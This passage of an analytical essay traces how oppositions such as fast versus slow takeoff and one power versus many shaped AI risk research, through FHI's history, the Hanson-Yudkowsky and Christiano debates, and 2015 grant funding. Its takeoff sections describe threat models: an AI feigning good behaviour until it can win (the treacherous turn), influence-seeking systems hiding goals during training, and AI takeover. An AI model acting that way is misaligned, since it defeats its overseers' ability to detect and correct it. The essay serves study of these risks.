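# How the framing of AI risk debates shaped which risks were studied

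## What a framing axis is and how one could steer research

Since about 2008, debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have centered on a few oppositions. One is whether AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it quickly or slowly. Another is whether one actor will become dominant or power will stay divided among many. Others contrast AI as a tool with AI as an agent that has its own goals, accidents with misuse, and present harms with later catastrophe. Researchers used these oppositions to describe their concerns and, in time, their work. Some risks that fit none of the oppositions received little study for years, and it is an open question how much the oppositions contributed to this.

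Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticized one such axis. They observed that analysts had come to divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. This division left out dangers that involve neither. For example, if AI makes a rival's missile submarines easier to find, a state that wants only to defend itself may feel pressed to strike first in a crisis, even though the AI worked as intended and no one misused it.

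A framing axis is an opposition between two poles, such as accident and misuse, that people use to sort AI risk scenarios. They place each scenario nearer one pole or the other and argue over which pole deserves more worry. The question "accident or misuse?" has no good answer in the submarine case.

A taxonomy is looser than an axis because it lists kinds, and a new kind needs only a new entry. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page from a group that researches the future of AI, lists four ways AI could threaten humanity's future: AI agents with bad goals take control, AI strengthens people with bad goals, somebody makes a catastrophic mistake with a new AI-made technology, or competition grows so fierce that everyone loses. Destructive competition fits in that list but has no place on an axis from accident to misuse. The border between the two is blurry, because accident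 and misuse also make a taxonomy with two entries, which becomes an axis once people treat them as the only kinds of risk.

A framing axis is an opposition, such as fast versus slow takeoff, that gives forecasters a question to answer. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. One forecaster might put a 30 per cent probability on fast takeoff, and another could give the opposite answer while still using the same axis.

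A threat model is a specific account of how AI leads to harm, which researchers use to decide what to work on. AI Impacts' scenario of malign agents, apparently the most discussed of its four, is close to a threat model. In this scenario, developers build AI systems that have goals and outperform people at strategy and other valuable work. The systems' goals favor a different future from the one people want, and the systems gain control either by accumulating economic and social power or by devising a plan to destroy humanity. AI Impacts allows for fast and slow versions, so the threat model is compatible with either end of the speed axis.

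### The people and the money

Few people took part in these arguments at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology author. Martin gave the university more than £70 million that year. *The misfit prodigy*, a journalist's account of Bostrom, reports that only a small portion went to FHI. Much of the detail that follows comes from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-time member who warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

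FHI's core topic was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. AI was one of several such risks. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and its first major project, funded by the EU, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which covered other dangers as well as AI. In 2006 the institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which led to LessWrong, the web forum where many of the later arguments took place.

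The turn to AI came through a book on existential risk in general that Bostrom began writing in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about superintelligent machines, meaning ones far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. By then FHI had held its first AI conference, in January 2011, and hired two technical safety researchers. Cambridge had a sibling institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, from 2012.

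The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) received larger sums after the book. The Martin School at Oxford had given it £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012. In 2015 FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good), gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI started a programme on the governance of AI under Allan Dafoe in 2017, because its members had come to think that a technical solution might not be enough. When the institute shut in April 2024, its closing statement noted that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now pursue topics that once had a marginal place in one philosophy department.

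On the technical side, the field took shape around alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this work from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned them into five research problems, including side effects, systems that game their reward, and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. All five concern how a system behaves or how people supervise it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts that critics later objected that such a technical focus sidelined AI's more complex effects on society, and that the field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. The field's boundaries are still disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point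 out that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were something other than research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would be the obvious definition.

The AI safety field was close-knit. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They also record how much a single donor could matter. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to the community through his foundation's Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same study to warn about monoculture. Both a vocabulary and a funder's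 preferences can spread fast among people who read the same forums, which makes their effects hard to tell apart afterwards.

### Framing, problem choice and undone science

The sociologist Erving Goffman did much to popularize the idea of a frame with his book *Frame Analysis* (1974). For Goffman, a frame is a scheme of interpretation that lets people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what goes on around them (quoted in *Methods of Analysis*, 2019). That covers nearly all of experience, so the communication scholar Robert Entman's narrower account is more useful for arguments in print.

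In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, sometimes all four. Calling a harm an "accident" can be enough to frame it. The word implies that the cause lies in the system, that careless engineering is at fault, and that better engineering is the natural remedy.

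Entman's best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option, but only 22 per cent did when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of people who would die.

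That result is about wording, though, and nobody in the experiment overlooked a third programme. Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to what an axis might do. American elites disagreed sharply over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, with war likely later, but they tacitly agreed that these were the options. Neither side included negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. Two camps that argue for years over fast and slow takeoff may similarly keep everyone thinking about speed, while a danger that does not depend on speed gets little attention.

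Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Framing also works best on people who know little about a subject and give it little thought. Researchers who spend years on AI risk are a very different audience, so framing's effect on them needs separate evidence.

Sociologists of science start instead from how researchers choose problems. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, recall two older ideas. Robert Merton wrote of "specified ignorance", what researchers know they do not know and think worth finding out. Harriet Zuckerman added that theoretical commitments can lead scientists to dismiss some of that ignorance as not worth studying. In 2006 Bostrom described FHI's agenda as opportunistic, in that the institute took up questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insight would do humanity the most good. An important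 question that nobody knew how to analyse would fail that test, however people described it.

Undone science is research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" although social movements or civil society groups call for it. The sociologist David Hess, one of the paper's co-authors, had developed the idea in earlier work. Drug research, for example, neglected rare diseases for a long time, until patients' associations won attention for them. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* lists among the reasons research may not happen that it costs too much or that nobody can profit from it.

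Two of Frickel and colleagues' cases are closer to framing. In one, regulators around the Great Lakes tested chlorinated chemicals one at a time, while Greenpeace and a binational advisory commission wanted to treat the whole class as suspect. Under the regulators' approach, no one searched systematically for chlorine-free substitutes. Jeff Howard, who studied the dispute, suggests that such gaps can go unstated until a challenger brings a different approach.

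In the other case, Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Specialists in alcohol said that Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence, and that trials teaching alcoholics to drink in moderation had become taboo as a result. These researchers themselves reported that a way of defining the problem kept them from a study they wanted to do. Kempner's team chose the sample to show the range of such experiences, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

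The term "undone science" has to be broadened somewhat to fit AI risk. Hess and Frickel had in mind outsiders opposing industry or the state, but many of those who pointed to neglected AI risks worked inside the field. Dafoe, for example, was directing FHI's governance centre when he and Zwetsloot published their essay. In the broader sense that suits this history, undone science is research that people call for but nobody, or almost nobody, carries out.

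### Four signs, and why they fall short of proof

If an axis did steer research, it should have left traces. Four are worth looking for in each case.

1. The axis came before the work. People were already arguing in its terms when the research began. Publication dates settle this only roughly, because drafts travel: participants at FHI's January 2011 conference had a manuscript of *Superintelligence* three years before the book came out.

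2. Researchers or funders gave the axis as their reason. A research agenda that argues from a fast takeoff to the urgency of a particular problem would count. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since people write them for an audience. Sandberg relates that FHI's early staff produced the "deliverables" their enhancement grant required while keeping room for the questions they really cared about.

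3. Work gathered at the poles. Papers and money cluster there, with little in between or off to the side. Much depends on who does the sorting, because a reader with two boxes will put everything in one of two boxes. Grants can mislead as well. A large part of the £13.3 million went unspent, because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring altogether.

4. A risk off the axis received little work, although someone had described it and people thought it likely. Neglect of a danger that everyone considers far-fetched needs no special explanation. If Howard is right about unstated gaps, this sign will also miss the risks that nobody had yet put into words.

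A case could show all four even if the axis had no effect. Bostrom's chapter on AI grew because he found the problem deeper than he had expected. A conviction like that can produce both a vocabulary and a research programme, and the vocabulary will usually come first because it takes less time to start using new terms than to hire researchers. People will then sincerely cite the axis as their reason, and work will concentrate at its poles because they already believed the danger lay there. Tractability, expected severity, funding and the division of labour between disciplines could also explain the neglect of other risks. Some research is infeasible. Advocates of a chlorine phase-out, for example, argued that no government could ever test so many compounds one by one.

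There is also no comparison case that would show whether framing changed what was studied. The field has had one history, in which the same few hundred people shared forums, funders and vocabulary, and nobody can rerun it with the same money and different words. Hindsight adds a bias, because the oppositions people still remember are probably the ones that attracted work.

Two other kinds of evidence would be stronger. One is testimony, like that of the alcohol specialists, from a researcher who wanted to study an AI risk but dropped it because it fitted neither side of the prevailing argument. The other is a change in vocabulary, while funding and methods stayed the same, followed by a change in what people studied.

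## Fast or slow takeoff

The dispute over takeoff speed is one of the oldest of these oppositions. It began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog FHI had started, where the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of posts, how advanced AI would arrive.

Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people would improve many technologies over decades, each invention making others possible, with no identifiable moment when the world changed. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local rise, nicknamed "foom", in which one project's AI would reach human level, start improving itself and leave everyone else behind within weeks or hours. A reader who followed the posts as they appeared recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which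 made his side look dated once machine learning took off.

A book later collected the posts of Hanson and Yudkowsky, along with the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Besides speed, they discussed the need for a theory of "Friendliness" (Yudkowsky's word for what people now call alignment), according to the Alignment Forum entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Bostrom turned the dispute into a model in *Superintelligence*. He sorted takeoffs by how long they last, and *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, gives his three durations: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. The speed itself comes from a ratio:

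rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply all the effort. Once the AI does most of the work, optimization power grows with the AI's own intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, for example by doubling every year. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is therefore compatible with both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. The speed of takeoff depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance behaves, which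 nobody could measure in 2014.

### Christiano's growth test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took up the gradualist side ten years after the first debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. His proposed test for a slow takeoff was whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

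World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. If growth in successive years runs 3, 6, 12, 25, 50 and then 100 per cent, output grows by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the last. This is a slow takeoff, even though the economy went from ordinary growth to doubling every year in five years. If growth instead runs 3, 3, 3, 3 and then 100 per cent, output rises by only 13 per cent in the four years before the jump, and the takeoff is fast.

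In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and Christiano joined afterwards. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) first disagree about the test. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5 per cent until an AI killed everyone, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth. He thought regulators would keep useful but imperfect AI out of most of the economy, so output would show little effect beforehand. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues similarly, from the gradualist side, that AI may improve steadily for years while its share of the economy is still too small to move total output.

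Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more deeply about how much impact the precursors of a powerful AI would have. Yudkowsky denied that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the impact. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where 10,000 generations reduce the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, but increase it about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times as large. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have not built spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. He expected AI developers to push for usefulness at every step, which would leave few such leaps to be made.

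Yudkowsky and Christiano both had plenty of analogies, and I doubt an outsider could have settled the debate by counting them. Their views were also closer than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Which arguments need a jump

In work done at FHI, Tom Adamczewski asked in 2019 what happens to the case for AI risk without the assumption of a discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability out of line with the earlier trend. Adamczewski found that three steps in the argument of *Superintelligence* depend on this assumption.

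A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or AI system to achieve complete world domination. An AI with such a lead must be far stronger than every other AI, but if progress is gradual, the next-best systems are nearly as strong as the best one.

Another risk is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If progress is gradual, earlier and less capable systems should fail to hide their bad goals or get caught trying to deceive people. A sudden jump in capability would skip these warnings.

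The last claim is that trial and error will fail. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they can't if the first serious one involves a system that nobody can switch off. A slow takeoff would give them smaller accidents to learn from first.

Some arguments for AI risk do not require a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, held that misaligned AIs could push human values aside even in a gradual scenario, because the risk depends on the gap between AIs and people, not the gap between the best AI and the next best. Adamczewski adds three risks that do not depend on misalignment: misuse, a greater chance of war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. Proponents had developed these arguments in much less detail than Bostrom had developed his.

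The obvious objection to the gradual version of misalignment is that people would fix the problem while the systems were still weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary answered that a visible fault may still be hard to fix, and that people may keep a somewhat misaligned system because it is useful. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, each becoming a political quarrel, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. This commenter was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less so of shorter ones.

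### Speed and continuity

A takeoff without a discontinuity can still be fast, but Adamczewski's analysis treats "no discontinuity" as if it meant plenty of time. Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, distinguished a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but fast, and argued that writers on AI safety had mostly lost confidence in a discontinuity but kept their other assumptions. A takeoff can be continuous or discontinuous, and fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

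| | Slow (decades or more) | Fast (a few years or less) |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Hanson's picture of 2008: many inventions, spread over decades | Christiano's "slow takeoff" in its quicker versions: rapid growth that builds on visible precursors |
| **Discontinuous** | A breakthrough suddenly yields human-level AI, which then takes decades to improve; few people have argued for this | Yudkowsky's picture of 2008: one project's AI leaps ahead within weeks or hours |

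Much of the confusion comes from the top right cell, which holds scenarios that people call slow but that would feel extremely fast to anyone living through them. Christiano's definitions also contributed, because he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across a wider economy. These differ in smoothness and in the number of actors as well as in speed.

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous, so a decisive strategic advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. At the ordinary pace, a six-month lead amounts to half a year of progress, but if a century's worth of progress happens each year, the same lead amounts to fifty years. Ajeya Cotra makes this argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology happen in each calendar year.

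The argument for a treacherous turn also partly holds if progress is continuous. In the 2021 exchange Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to conceal 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait, and then to act once it can conceal everything. Its behaviour can therefore change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly. Continuous progress makes trial and error a little more workable because it produces intermediate systems to learn from, though people may have only weeks to learn from each.

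### Theory first, or experiments

Anyone who expects superintelligence within days of human-level AI has to finish the theory beforehand, without testing it, and it must work on the first attempt. Astral Codex Ten argues that a slow takeoff makes it less important to get each technical detail right in advance and more important to be able to steer governments and companies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, worked much as someone expecting a fast takeoff would. Its researchers studied mathematical questions about idealized agents, such as how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, and how it should make decisions when others can read its source code. This programme became known as agent foundations. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the foundation's Holden Karnofsky asked whether such work was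 likely to help directly. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some unknown project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its AI safe. Karnofsky suggested that the work had a second purpose, to attract the right community of people, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed.

Recruitment has little to do with takeoff speed. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, also favoured problems because they were tractable, because few others were working on them, and because people could not leave them to the AI systems that came before the dangerous one. Only the last reason has much to do with takeoff speed.

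In 2016 Christiano instead proposed "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that developers will reach human-level AI with methods much like the existing ones, and aims to learn how to align those. The next year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. Developers later trained chatbots with later versions of this technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such experiments help with future systems only if lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan explicitly relied on AI progress being approximately continuous.

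The dates only loosely fit the idea that each view of takeoff produced its own research programme. Prosaic alignment came two years before *Takeoff speeds*, and Christiano argued for it mainly from a premise about what AI would be made of. Someone could accept that premise and still expect a fast takeoff. Researchers also had much less to experiment on in 2008. By 2016 deep learning had produced systems that could be trained and tested cheaply, and that alone would have drawn people towards experiments.

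The axis had a clearer effect on forecasting. AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to past growth, using estimates of world output, some reaching into prehistory, to check whether the economy had ever doubled in one period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Hardly anyone would have asked this if Christiano had not put the question that way. Grace also looked for discontinuities in the history of other technologies. Open Philanthropy published a long report that estimates takeoff speed from the amount of computing power needed to train AI. The tag page *AI takeoff* lists many more posts, including "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage".

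### Two ways to fail slowly

In 2019 Christiano published "What failure looks like", a post describing catastrophe without the sudden takeover of the older stories. It has two parts.

The opening part is about measurement. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure and poor at pursuing those they can't. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make customers buy something than to make them better off. As AI takes over more of the economy, companies and governments get better at hitting measurable targets. For a while this looks like prosperity, and people patch the worst failures with new rules. Gradually, though, and without a single turning point, human reasoning loses out to systems that are better at manipulating it, and people can no longer control society's direction.

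The other part is about systems that seek influence. Training may produce some by accident, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence while people are watching. These systems spread through the economy. Then a war, cyberattack or other shock sets off a chain of failures, and people discover that they can't take back control.

Influence-seeking systems became the subject of a large research programme. In the same year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed how a trained system might pretend to share its trainers' goals, and laboratories later built models with hidden goals to see whether safety training would remove them. Researchers also did some technical work on the measurement story, studying how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge themselves. For years they gave little attention to the story's social half, in which institutions lose the ability to correct course,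 though writers on gradual disempowerment eventually took it up.

Takeoff speed can't explain the difference, because both parts assume a fairly slow takeoff. Tractability explains a good deal of it. A researcher can train a model to hide a goal and check whether a given method finds it, but nobody can rerun an economy. Most people in the field were computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers, while the missing work needed economists and political scientists. Severity was also in doubt, and Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether harms of this kind counted as "existential risk". But a 2020 survey of researchers found no single scenario that clearly dominated their expectations, so it would be too simple to say that they ignored the measurement story because they thought it far-fetched.

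Framing may also have made the measurement part harder to turn into a research project. That part has no villain and no decisive moment, whereas the influence-seeking part still ends with machines taking over, an outcome familiar to readers of *Superintelligence*. I find this explanation plausible, but I know of no researcher who has given it.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The dispute over speed now concerns the next few years. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months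 earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up so soon at less than 4 per cent.

All of them now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods gave dates for the automated researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Such forecasts can change a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was only about 65 per cent as fast as in their own earlier scenario.

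Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November. According to Patel's introduction, Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" over three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

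The phrase refers to a feedback loop in which AIs keep making AI research more efficient, over many orders of magnitude, with a fixed stock of chips. Whether such a loop can continue is a more specific version of Bostrom's old question about recalcitrance. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find without more chips, the loop slows and stops, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it won't.

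Christiano has moved closer to expecting a fast takeoff. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as seeing very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". If superintelligence came that soon and world output then doubled within a year, with no four-year doubling beforehand, the takeoff would be fast by the test he proposed in 2018. It could still be continuous, because the speed-up in AI research that METR measured is the kind of precursor he had predicted.

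Others reject both fast and slow takeoff. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI soon but no takeoff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended a similar position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organizations have to change how they work. Fast progress inside AI companies does not by itself refute this. A software-only explosion would be a serious problem for their view, however, because AI companies would be using their own AI and would not have to wait for others to adopt it.

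Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power, a weakened press and democratic decline matter more than the catastrophes that the takeoff debate centred on.

### Misalignment as common ground

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much warning people would get and which research could use that warning. Both considered misaligned AI systems the main danger. Neither's argument depended on what happens if AI systems follow instructions and states or companies use them to compete.

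The first of the four signs is present but weak. The 2008 debate came before most of the research, but Yudkowsky was already calling for a theory of Friendliness by then, and prosaic alignment preceded the essay that best defends a slow takeoff. The evidence for the second is mixed. People cited takeoff speed as a reason for their choices, but they also cited tractability, recruitment and expectations about what AI would be built from. Adamczewski complained in 2019 that it was often unclear which argument motivated anyone.

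The third sign did appear for a time, when research was divided between experiments and MIRI's theoretical work. Experiments on existing models then became the usual way to study alignment, including among people who expect a very fast takeoff.

The fourth sign, a known risk that got little work, is the clearest. An alignment researcher commenting on Adamczewski's summary wrote that the risks unrelated to alignment seemed worth more investigation, that their own work did not really address any of them, and that they had "no idea how likely the risks are". This is good evidence of neglect, but the reason the researcher gave was ignorance about likelihood, not a belief that takeoff speed was the only question worth asking. People who expect a fast takeoff can also study other dangers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes very rapid progress and is largely about problems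 that aligned superintelligence would not solve, or would arrive too late to solve, such as how to share power afterwards.

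## One dominant power or many

An AI that leaps ahead of every other might take over the world alone, and people who expected a very fast takeoff often assumed that it would. But how many powers remain at the end is a separate question from how fast takeoff happens. Before the debates of 2008, Bostrom (2005) had already named one possible outcome in *What is a Singleton?*, which defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

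Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, among which he listed arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary pathways that lead to dreadful outcomes. His example of inequality was a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else. His main worry about singletons was that one might turn out bad. People can leave a badly run state, and its rivals can overtake it, but a singleton has no rivals. He thought that a singleton would probably form.

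By 2005 Bostrom had described two dangers: a small group could use advanced technology to seize power, or competition could lead the world to an outcome nobody wants. He analysed the second in more detail in another 2005 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, but detailed study of the first came much later.

Multipolar scenarios, the opposite case, have a looser definition. Grace (2015), in the workshop announcement *Event*, described them as futures in which society still contains a large number of similarly influential agents. The tag page *Multipolar Scenarios* requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. Two rival AI superpowers would meet the tag page's definition but hardly Grace's. *Superintelligence* covers multipolar outcomes in one of its fifteen chapters.

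### Hanson's crowded world

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gave the most detailed picture of a multipolar future. Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, assumed that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it before anyone built human-level AI another way. Such an emulation, or em, would think like the person it came from, and an employer could train one for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson used standard economics, physics and sociology to work out what would follow.

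Once scans of about a thousand people compete for work, Hanson expects copying to push almost all wages down to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. In his scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks, and ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and work most of the time. The era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

Humans quickly lose their jobs, and Hanson told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that all of them must retire. In the book they live comfortably on the margins of em society, though he adds that the instability of em civilization limits how long such slow-living retirees can expect to survive. He also thought that one vote per em would work badly, and considered weighting votes by how fast an em runs. Whether this future is pleasant or fatal for humans depends largely on whether they can keep their property among ems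 that think a thousand times faster.

### Racing to be first

Most early research on many competing actors dealt with the period before anyone has powerful AI, when several developers are trying to build it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a game. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

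A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Nobody gains from a further change when the two effects balance:

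*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

This holds as long as µ is smaller than *en*; above that, every team chooses total safety. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
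| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk, and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, additional teams make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

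Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the first AI would be extremely powerful, so their model of an AI race has many players but only one winner. They recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Merging makes sense in their model because the only catastrophe is an AI that goes wrong. The model leaves out what a successful winner does with its power and what happens if several teams succeed. Research on races thus left most questions about a world with many powers unexplored.

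### A workshop and 37 grants

AI Impacts held a workshop on multipolar scenarios on 26 January 2015, which Hanson attended, and put the participants' suggestions online. Its *List of multipolar research projects* includes several questions about what happens after the race.

One question is about people who own capital. In a simple economic model, they become very rich during a transition to AI, and their wealth gives humans a way to influence the future. The participants asked whether this is plausible if the owners do no intellectual work, and whether people could keep their investments while faster minds experience what feels like aeons. They suggested looking at data on past expropriations. Another question is about democracy, since one vote per person may become unstable if anyone with resources can quickly use them to create new agents. The list also includes a risk distinctive to multipolar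 worlds, which is that evolutionary dynamics lead to an outcome nobody wanted at the start.

On 11 February, *Multipolar research questions* (Grace, 2015) offered its list of questions as inspiration to anyone thinking of applying for the Future of Life Institute's new grants. The grants are therefore a small natural test, because the questions were available to likely applicants before the Institute gave out the money.

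The Future of Life Institute chose 37 grant winners from nearly 300 applicants. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. The original announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, put it at about $7 million and summarized each project.

Any count depends on the rule. A narrow one includes a grant only if its summary takes up human capital-holders, the future of democracy or evolutionary dynamics that nobody wanted. Two of the 37 then qualify, both in part:

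- Michael Webb, at Stanford, wanted to find the best path for taxes and subsidies on the way to a fully automated economy. This concerns how people without jobs will live, but not whether owners keep any influence.
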